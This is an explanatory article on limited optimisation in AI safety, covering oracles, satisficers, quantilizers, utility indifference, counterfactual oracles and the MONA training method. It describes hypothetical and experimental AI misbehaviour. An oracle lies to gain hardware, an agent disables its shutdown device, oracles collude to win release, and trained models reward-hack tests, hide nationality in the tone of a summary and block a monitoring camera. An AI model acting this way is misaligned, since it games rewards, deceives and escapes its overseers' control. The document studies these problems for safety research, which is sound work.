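# Limited optimisation in AI safety: oracles, satisficers, quantilizers and other alternatives to unbounded maximisation

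## Why might an AI that always takes the best-scoring option be dangerous?

Limited optimisation is a family of proposals for AI systems that pursue a goal without maximising it. Much of AI works by optimisation, in which designers write down a score and a system searches for whatever raises it. With weak systems, more search usually means better results. AI safety researchers worry about very capable systems that search very hard, because the score nearly always leaves out something the designers care about, and some ways of raising almost any score involve gathering money, computing power or control. Nobody knows how to perfect the score, so the proposals try to limit the optimisation. Some restrict the system to answering questions, some have it stop at "good enough", and some have it choose partly at random.

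All of them depart from one idealised agent, the expected utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, and the sum is over the possible outcomes s. A maximiser calculates this sum for every available action and always takes the action with the highest sum.

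Suppose that a trading program's utility is its profit in thousands of dollars, and that it has three options.

| Option | Possible results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buy government bonds | Gain 3 for certain | 3 |
| Buy a spread of shares | 60% chance of gaining 10, 40% chance of losing 5 | 4 |
| Flood a small market with orders to move the price | 90% chance of gaining 20, 10% chance of losing 10 | 17 |

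The maximiser floods the market. It would do the same if that option led by a hundredth of a point.

One reason to model an AI as such a single-minded agent comes from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem, which holds that an agent must act as if it maximised some expected utility, or others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, and so drift towards maximising expected utility, whatever its original design. This is a forecast about advanced systems, and present ones fit the model only loosely.

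### The score and the intention

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a maximiser that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. The example appears in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*. Money here is a proxy, a measurable goal that only approximates what the designers want, and it does not measure the harm a crash would do.

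If flooding the market also carries a one-in-ten chance of a crash that costs other people $1 million, its expected harm is 100 in the table's units, and its true value is 17 − 100 = −83. The program's arithmetic is correct, but its score leaves out other people's losses.

The designers can add a penalty for crashes, but the list of things worth adding has no obvious end. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. In its model, a task has N separate qualities, the evaluation measures only K of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. If the evaluation influences the agent's behaviour at all, each unmeasured quality typically gets less effort than the designers would choose, and never more. The overall result is worse than the best one available.

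They also argue that the gap widens when agents use tools. The number of tool pairs that might interact grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so unless spending on evaluation keeps pace, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

However, this proof covers only neglect, and the worry about maximisers is that they will cause harm. In Wang and Huang's model, the worst an agent can do with an unmeasured quality is ignore it. A market crash does active damage to something the score omits. Whether hard optimisation leads to results like that depends on how the proxy and the goal are related.

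### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now use the name for almost any case in which a measure stops working once someone targets it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal. Optimising less helps with some of these much more than with others.

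**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the option with the highest score probably owes its score partly to merit and partly to luck. If merit and luck are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, an option that scores 10 has an expected merit of only 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team picked by height alone, whose players will tend to disappoint anyone who expected the general trend to hold in full. Better statistics may help a little, but optimising less does not help, because an option that scores 10 is still a better bet than one that scores 8.

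**Causal Goodhart** arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, as carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a reward model, which is a program that learns to score answers, may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores will then yield longer answers that are no better. Moderation helps in some causal cases. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who chooses sites for windmills using a model of wind speed. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind and invalidate the model.

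**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual example, a colonial government in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The adversary may also come from inside the system. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a rich enough space of possible plans will include some that implement adversarial strategies, and that a stronger search is more likely to find one.

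**Extremal Goodhart** gives the clearest reason to limit optimisation. A proxy can track the goal closely over every option that anyone has examined and still fail at the extremes, because options with extreme scores are unlike the examined ones. Suppose the true value of turning a dial to x is x − 0.01x³, but the designers have only watched the dial between 0 and 1 and use x itself as the proxy. Over that range the proxy is never off by more than 0.01. A maximiser turns the dial as far as it will go, because the proxy keeps rising. At 5 the true value is 3.75, still a large improvement, but at 10 it is back to zero and at 20 it is −60.

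Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case "model insufficiency", where the designers fit too simple a curve, leaving out terms that are tiny until the system moves to where they are large. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship differs between regions. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who had learned the lower rule perfectly could still predict wind speed wrongly higher up.

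The best setting of the dial is about 5.8, well above the 0 to 1 range the designers have seen and well below the maximum. So a system that pushed the proxy fairly hard and then stopped would do better than one that stayed in the familiar range, and far better than a maximiser. But nobody could work out that setting from data in the familiar range.

Testing may not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation, then fail suddenly as the system grows stronger. A good enough probability distribution over everything that might go wrong would solve the problem in principle, but they doubt that anyone could trust such a distribution once a search has selected plans because they look good according to it.

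How bad the failure gets depends on the tail of the proxy's error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). If huge errors almost never happen, an option needs some real merit to reach a huge score. But if huge errors are more common than huge merit, most of the top-scoring options owe their scores to error. Designers will seldom know which situation they are in, because they have hardly ever seen the cases that make up the tail.

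### Instrumental convergence

Another danger would remain even if the score perfectly measured the task the designers had in mind. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which are useful for almost any goal, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people to get them. Finally, it has reason to protect its utility function, because a robot with a different one would win fewer games.

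The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain intermediate aims would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Another is keeping its present final goals, though Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can rely on its promises.

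Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns, for example, without any urge to do so, because not filing causes trouble for nearly everything else they want to do.

Power-seeking here means choosing actions that maintain or increase an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that capable agents will tend to do this. Thorstad (2026) disputes this prediction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it to the point of catastrophe.

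### Two hopes and three kinds of limit

People who propose limited optimisation therefore hope that a system which optimises less will exploit the errors in its goal less and also seek less power. A design can reduce the exploitation of errors without reducing power-seeking.

A maximiser asked to lower cancer rates might do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions. In its announcement, MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would be less likely to adopt such a plan or to seize resources, provided that these actions count as bizarre under its trusted range.

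The proviso is much safer in the cancer case, because hardly anyone fights cancer by spreading another disease. But many people begin by raising money, hiring staff and buying computers, and a system that kept to ordinary plans would do those things too. The chess robot raises a related difficulty because its goal contains no error. A design that guards only against errors would not change the robot's reasons for avoiding shutdown.

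Designers can also limit what the system is able to affect. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. As an oracle, the trading program would recommend trades, and a person would decide whether to place them.

Another approach is to set a level of success that counts as enough. This idea is older than AI safety. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that real people cannot carry out the calculations that maximising demands. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an action that leads only to satisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so it can make sense to take $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000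 would have followed. Looking for a satisfactory option can also take much less effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and that a player looking only for a clearly winning position could get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

Simon soon named this way of choosing "satisficing". A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Simon used a threshold because people have limited powers of calculation. In AI safety, the threshold has to restrain a system that may be very powerful, which is harder. If the trading program's threshold is 4, buying shares and flooding the market are both acceptable options.

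Finally, designers can limit how hard the system selects among its options, as in Taylor's quantilizer. If the trading program picked at random from the more profitable half of the actions careful human traders take, it would seldom flood a market, because those traders rarely do so.

Limiting an AI in one of these places does not limit it in the others. For example, an oracle that can only recommend trades may still search every possible recommendation for the highest-scoring one.

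## What did Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom propose in 2012?

The main study of oracles is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, published in *Minds and Machines*. Correcting the goals of a superintelligent system had proved harder than people expected, so they asked how much it would help to restrict the system to answering questions.

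One attraction of oracles, Armstrong argues in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, is that people who disagree about almost everything else could agree on what a safe one is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an AI that acts for itself, but they would all want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately. Armstrong guesses that this makes a safe oracle many orders of magnitude easier to specify, though his argument doesn't depend on taking that estimate literally.

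### The design

The 2012 proposal does not depend on how the AI is built, but it makes three assumptions. First, the oracle runs on a physically bounded machine, such as a computer, so there is a clear boundary between its inside and outside. Second, its operators can safely switch it off and return it to a known starting state. Third, its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only store that the operators can attach or remove. Without that store, a reset might erase everything the oracle knew about the world and leave it of little use.

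Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also treat the oracle's intelligence as separate from its utility function. The intelligence predicts the results of each possible answer, and the utility function scores those results. If the two are separate, designers can change what the oracle pursues without making it less capable, which is how some of the limits below work.

An advanced AI may not divide into such separate parts. Armstrong discussed a related idea on the forum LessWrong in 2010, under the title *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, and one commenter objected that an AI's way of valuing outcomes would probably be "some sort of global function" and not a separable piece of code. Today's language models fit the commenter's description better than the paper's. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside them, and nobody can identify the ones that make up a utility function.

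Even if designers can write the utility function, asking an oracle to "answer accurately" isn't enough, because most questions have many accurate answers. An oracle asked what a new dam will do to a river could truthfully reply that the river will still contain water, or give the future position of every grain of silt. The designers want an answer that is relevant and that people can understand, and both depend on what people care about.

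Designers could have people grade the oracle's answers and let it learn from the grades, but the grades would measure only how accurate the answers seem to the graders. According to Armstrong's companion paper, it is much easier to teach an AI a complicated idea through feedback than to write the idea down, but much harder to check afterwards what the AI has learned.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the oracle says 5%, but a 99% chance if the oracle says 99%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate. If the designers score forecasts by squared error, a standard method, the expected error is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. The oracle scores better by causing the panic, because the outcome is less uncertain at 99% than at 5%.

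*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this effect, called performativity, among the fundamental issues with oracles. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the more general point that even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the future more predictable.

### Limiting what the oracle can say and know

Because the oracle's goal is hard to get right, safety depends largely on other restrictions. The simplest is to limit the oracle's output. In Armstrong's example, it can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply carries at most about 1.6 bits, compared with about 10 bits for a probability given to three significant figures and thousands for a page of text.

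Restricting the oracle's replies limits its means of affecting the world but leaves its incentives to do so unchanged. Even a single "yes" can change the direction of a research programme. The restriction also weakens with use, because twenty replies with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, and operators who get terse replies will need to ask more follow-up questions. Allowing fuller replies might even be safer if it saves enough questions.

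Operators can also restrict the oracle to a domain. If its knowledge were kept in a detachable store, they could attach only the chemistry needed for a chemistry question, leaving the oracle less able to work out how its answer might serve some wider aim. But the companion paper casts doubt on controlling the information the oracle receives. A superintelligent system might infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the people asking would have no good way to measure how much they had revealed. Restricting the oracle to chemistry may therefore limit its answers without limiting what it knows.

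### Why an accurate oracle might want a bigger computer

Other restrictions target the oracle's incentives. Computing power is a good test case because it is useful for almost any goal. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that it would be useful even to an oracle that aims only at correct beliefs.

Suppose an oracle will face 100 questions, and its utility is the number it answers correctly. On its present hardware it has an 80% chance of being right each time, so if it answers each one as accurately as it can, it can expect to score 80. With a much larger computer, its chance would be 95%. Suppose also that a certain wrong answer to the first question would lead the operators to buy the larger computer. The oracle would lose the first point but could expect to score 99 × 0.95, or about 94, on the rest. An oracle that maximises expected utility would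 therefore give the wrong answer, even though its utility depends only on how many answers are correct.

If the operators reset the oracle after each answer and its utility counts only the current question, the honest attempt is worth 0.8 and the wrong answer 0. The larger computer would arrive too late to help with that question, so the oracle has no reason to seek it.

Both changes are necessary. A reset erases the oracle's memory, which stops it from carrying a plan from one question to the next. But if its utility still counted correct answers given after the reset, it would have a reason to prepare for them beforehand. Armstrong claims only that resetting prevents "certain types of long term plans". It doesn't prevent plans that benefit the oracle within a single question. If the oracle has a month to work on a hard problem, getting another computer after a week would still help.

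A time limit deals with some of those plans. If the oracle must answer within an hour, using only specified resources, then hardware that arrives next week cannot improve the answer. But it is hard to state the rule so that the machine understands it as people do. An oracle that could redefine its own clock might run past the hour while still meeting the deadline as it defines it. The companion paper also considers an oracle that discovers a new theory of physics and concludes that the objects named in its rules do not exist, in which case the rules would no longer apply to anything.

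A deadline also controls only when the answer arrives. An oracle that must answer within one minute could still choose an answer for the effects that answer would have ten years later, if its utility function counts those effects.

### Caring less about the future

Designers could therefore make the utility function itself short-sighted, by applying a high discount rate. The agent multiplies each future reward by a factor that shrinks with delay:

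U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward after t days and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, each day of delay halves a reward's present value, so a reward 30 days away counts for about a billionth of its size. Most slow plans for gathering resources stop being worthwhile, because they give up reward now for reward later.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom object that short-term goals can be chained together into long-term ones. In financial markets, for example, someone who plans to sell a share tomorrow still cares about the company's profits in ten years, because tomorrow's buyer will pay more for a company with good prospects. That buyer may also plan to sell within a day, and a chain of such traders may together finance a project that takes a decade. An oracle with a steep discount rate could likewise have an immediate reason to take each step of a long project.

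Another, simpler weakness is that discounting shrinks distant rewards but never reduces them to zero. At the rate above, two billion units of reward a month from now are still worth nearly 2 units today, so discounting gives no firm protection unless something also limits the size of the rewards.

### Calculated indifference

The most unusual restriction comes from Armstrong's technical report *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to destroy it with a device if it misbehaves. A maximiser would normally have reason to disable the device. Armstrong proposes leaving the AI's goals unchanged except for a correction that makes it value the device working exactly as much as the device failing.

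The correction requires a random event, X, such as a quantum measurement, placed between the trigger and the device. If X comes out as 1, which is nearly certain, the device works. If X comes out as 0, it fails. Let u be the AI's original utility function. The corrected function, v, leaves the worlds where X = 0 alone and changes the value of each world where X = 1:

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E is a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds in E where X is 1, and U(E₀) is the average where X is 0. Averaging v over the first group gives U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), so the two groups have equal average value under v, whatever u is.

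Suppose that the AI assigns a utility of 0 to being destroyed and 10 to carrying on, that disabling the device reduces its utility by 1, and that X has a 99% chance of being 1.

| Choice | Utility if X = 1 | Utility if X = 0 | Expected utility under u | Expected utility under v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the device alone | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Disable the device | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The AI disables the device under its original utility function but not under the corrected one, where it behaves as if X were certain to be 0. Designers can make this correction without knowing why the AI values continuing at 10 or what it would do with the time, which makes the method attractive for goals too complicated to understand.

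Designers could get the same behaviour by altering the AI's beliefs so that it actually believed the device would fail. In the LessWrong discussion, Armstrong preferred to alter the utilities, because an AI with altered beliefs might one day see an event it considered impossible, which he thought was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI".

Armstrong suggested applying the same correction to an oracle's answers. Each answer would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone sees it, and the oracle would be made indifferent to whether that happens. It would then choose its answer as though nobody were going to read it. In the earlier example, the oracle would no longer expect the wrong answer to bring a larger computer, so it would have no reason to give that answer. Later oracle designs turned this idea into formal reward rules.

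*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how a similar correction works when an agent moves from one job to another. In its example, a robot checks people at the door of a concert, giving wristbands to those old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can judge age correctly from appearance two-thirds of the time. If it does the first job as well as it can, its expected reward per visitor is about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later, its expected reward is 0.99, even after penalties from occasional human checks. When the robot changes jobs, the correction gives it the reward it would have earned by continuing in the first job, minus the reward it expects to earn in the second, so it gains nothing from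 handing out extra wristbands.

### Where indifference gives out

LessWrong commenters looked for flaws in the idea. One imagined an indifferent agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be destroyed if it loses. It survives only if it wins, so the correction might seem to credit the destroyed agent with a winner's utility, which would give the agent a reason to play. Armstrong answered that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. The ticket has already lost in both groups of worlds by the time X happens, so the agent receives only a loser's utility. The commenter accepted this.

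A more serious objection was that the correction covers only one event. An AI indifferent to one shutdown device would still have its usual reasons to guard against all the others. Armstrong agreed that indifference to the device might have little effect on the eventual outcome.

The 2010 report also warns that an AI able to rewrite itself might keep the correction but undermine its purpose in some other way. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that in their version, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest making the correction slightly uneven, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it.

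An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown instruction also won't necessarily cooperate with shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) notes that such an agent need not maintain equipment used only during shutdown, make sure that it receives the right instruction, or avoid building other agents that resist shutdown.

### Limiting scope without limiting selection

An oracle with all of these restrictions could still be a full expected utility maximiser. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* says that an oracle may be either a tool with no goals of its own or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Yudkowsky doubted that the first kind was possible, because even plain question-answering takes a lot of optimisation. A system has to direct its own thinking to find one good answer among countless bad ones.

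Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to build on the first kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals. They accept that goal-directed behaviour might emerge anyway, and that an oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who act on them.

The 2012 paper proposes limiting what an AI can affect, what it knows and how far ahead it looks, while Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard the AI selects among its options. These two kinds of limit overlap when the output is very narrow, since an oracle with three possible replies can only choose the best of three. But an oracle that writes a full page chooses from a vast number of possible pages, and a reset or a deadline does not change how it picks one. A designer could combine the two kinds of limit by having an oracle draw at random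 from its better answers.

### A guarded verdict

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". In the companion paper, Armstrong called the review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". He considered physical confinement always worth having but never sufficient, and the other methods ranged from insufficient to "downright dangerous". He still saw strong grounds for steering research towards oracles, because their problems were simpler than those of a general AI and more tools were available.

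How much simpler it is to make an oracle safe is open to dispute. According to LessWrong's overview, Luke Muehlhauser, later MIRI's director, argued that an oracle with goals can affect the world so deeply through its answers that it is safe only if those goals fully match human ones. Anyone who could arrange that could build a safe AI of any kind and wouldn't need an oracle. In his companion paper, Armstrong accepts much of this, agreeing that a fully safe utility function for an oracle would be about as hard to write as one for an AI that acts freely. The case for oracles then rests on partial safety measures, which are easier to add to a system that only answers questions.

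Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also worried about competition. Each restriction makes the oracle slower or less useful, so a developer who drops one may get ahead of one who keeps it. For example, Grace's notes on Bostrom's book explain that if a person has to understand and approve every decision, the AI can go no faster than the person, and a rival without that check may win the business. In 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still described economic pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant force pushing AI towards autonomy.

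## Can an AI be built not to care what its answers cause?

The 2012 restrictions left an oracle with reasons to influence people through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove those reasons by changing what the oracle is rewarded for. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, a reward-maximising oracle would give the answer that gets it released, whatever the question.

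If the operators always ended the oracle's run, with no reward, before reading its answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but also none to help them. The counterfactual oracle design keeps the early shutdown and adds a reason to be accurate.

### The counterfactual oracle

Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that a random event erases the answer before anyone sees it. When that happens, an automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see how things turn out, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

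R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its honest expectation. Negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

The expected reward for an answer o is therefore

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

As long as the oracle can't influence the random draw, P(E) is the same for every answer and has no effect on which one is best. The best answer is therefore the one that maximises the expected score in the worlds where the erasure happens. This is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. The answer can't change F in those worlds, because nobody reads it. An answer designed to talk the operators into releasing the oracle would not improve its expected score, since the oracle is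 scored only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the rule on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Because investors and customers react to a published forecast, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. This is the intended behaviour, since the network was learning to predict profits unaffected by its forecasts.

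An oracle rewarded for its accuracy after publication would forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, and publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. Similarly, in the previous section, a forecast that the bank would fail set off the panic that made it true. A counterfactual oracle would report the bank's chance of failing if no forecast were published, and a panic would not increase its reward.

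The design puts no limit on the length of an answer. Operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also let the oracle choose what to forecast, for instance by asking it to name the most likely winner of an election and give a probability. Under one suitable rule, naming a candidate whose chance is p and reporting that chance honestly has an expected score of p². The expected score is 0.25 for a candidate with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the oracle names the favourite.

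This design limits which consequences count towards the reward, but the oracle still searches as hard as it can for a high-scoring answer. Much of the danger now lies in the automatic scorer. If a string of text would make the scoring program crash and award full marks, a capable enough oracle would have a strong incentive to output it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the scorer.

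### What erasure costs

The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the unread ones. It can score only questions with a measurable answer, and someone has to measure it. If operators ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to be willing to test the treatment whenever the system's answer is hidden from them.

Training is slow too, because the oracle learns only from erased runs. With a 1% chance of erasure, it needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand training examples. With a 50% chance it would need only 2,000, but the operators would lose half the answers.

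Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators from putting a question to a second oracle when the first oracle's answer disappears. If the first oracle can predict that they will do this, it will expect them to read the second oracle's answer whenever its own goes unread. Its forecast would then include the influence of that second answer, so the second oracle might still shape events. The operators wanted to know what would happen if they read neither answer, so they have to go without one.

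Such forecasts may also not be useful. Armstrong's forum post *The germ of an idea* had suggested an oracle indifferent to being read. It reminded one commenter of an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions. The commenter repeated a concern about that proposal, that the more an oracle benefits humanity, the less relevant its forecasts of a world that can't read them become. If a central bank relied on an oracle to set interest rates, a forecast of next year's inflation that assumed the bank never saw it would describe a bank working without its main source of information.

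This objection is right about some questions and wrong about others. Each erasure removes only the current answer, so the imagined world still contains everything people learned from earlier ones. If few people will act on a forecast, the imagined world differs little from the real one. For a warning, the imagined world is the one people want to know about. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier, for example, wants to know what the river will do if the town does nothing. But the town can't learn from that forecast how well the barrier will work.

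A better reply is to choose questions whose answers stay useful. In 2019 Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design asked what people would have achieved if they had done a piece of difficult work themselves, and Armstrong judged Wei Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful. For example, operators might ask for the report that a team of engineers would write after a year on some problem. If the answer is erased, the team spends the year on the problem and writes the report, and the scorer compares it with the oracle's answer. Otherwise the operators can read the predicted report today. The prediction assumes nobody read the answer, but it is still useful because the operators wanted the team's unaided work.

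An oracle used like this saves time, but its answers can't be better than what the team would have produced on its own. Somebody also has to pay for a year of engineering whenever the random draw requires the team to do the work itself.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design in the 2017 paper lets people read every answer and makes the answers too small to be dangerous. Its operators list the permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. If the operators can estimate the length of the shortest harmful message, they can permit all shorter messages, though nobody knows how to make that estimate for a very intelligent system.

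As with the 2012 resets, the reward must cover only the current episode, which here means one answer and the events up to a fixed end point. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers.

Suppose the list names 26 companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding the oracle by the company's final rank r:

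R = (26 − r) / 25

The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.92 for the third-best and 0 for the worst. This time the forecast is public before the week begins, so it can affect the share prices that determine the reward. If a mention adds half a point to any company's share price, the best choice stays the same. But if a mention does nothing for a large company and doubles the price of a tiny one, the oracle should name the tiny one, however poor its prospects were.

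Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely. Telling the two apart requires knowing how people will react to the answer, which may be hard in the cases where an oracle would be most useful.

Unlike the counterfactual design, the short list lets people judge the results however they like, without defining success in advance. If they want to know which research project to fund, for example, they can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

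Several oracles working together can defeat the restriction. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which can distinguish 32 answers, but need to choose among 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check either half alone, they can reward the oracles only after reading all 10 bits, and each oracle does better by supplying half of a message that leads to the oracles' release. The oracles don't need to communicate if each can work out what the other will do. The operators can prevent this by checking and rewarding one half before asking for the other, but only if the question splits into parts that can be checked separately.

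A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers, and its reward covers only the current episode. It still picks the answer on that list with the highest expected reward, including any reward that comes from the answer's effects on the world during the episode.

### MONA: no credit for later steps

Most of the systems that companies now want to build act over many steps, as well as answering questions. The usual training method, reinforcement learning, credits each action with the rewards that follow later, so a system can learn a long plan that nobody intended. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train such agents without crediting actions for later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

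Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement, made before seeing the results, of how useful the action will eventually be. The agent can still learn to take actions that bring future benefits, but only when the overseer can see why they would.

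Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the trainers score the program by those same tests. Thorough tests earn 1.0 and lead to a program that earns 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 1.0. Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because their total reward is higher, at 1.9 against 1.6. MONA reinforces the thorough tests because it counts only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1.0 against 0.9.

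Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests, and the pattern held across ten repetitions.

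Another experiment concerned hidden reasoning. The model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for any mention of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A model that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored well above this while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants in a gloomier tone than Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to decide by the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

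The last setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's released data. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, while with MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that always cheated at the start, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

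These are small, purpose-built settings, and the figures for the grid come from an overseer with perfect foresight. The harder problem is how to produce the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from how well a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the cheating returned, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, because approval learned from the plan's actual results can reward a trick the overseer missed. The counterfactual oracle can safely learn from real results only because its answer had no chance to affect them.

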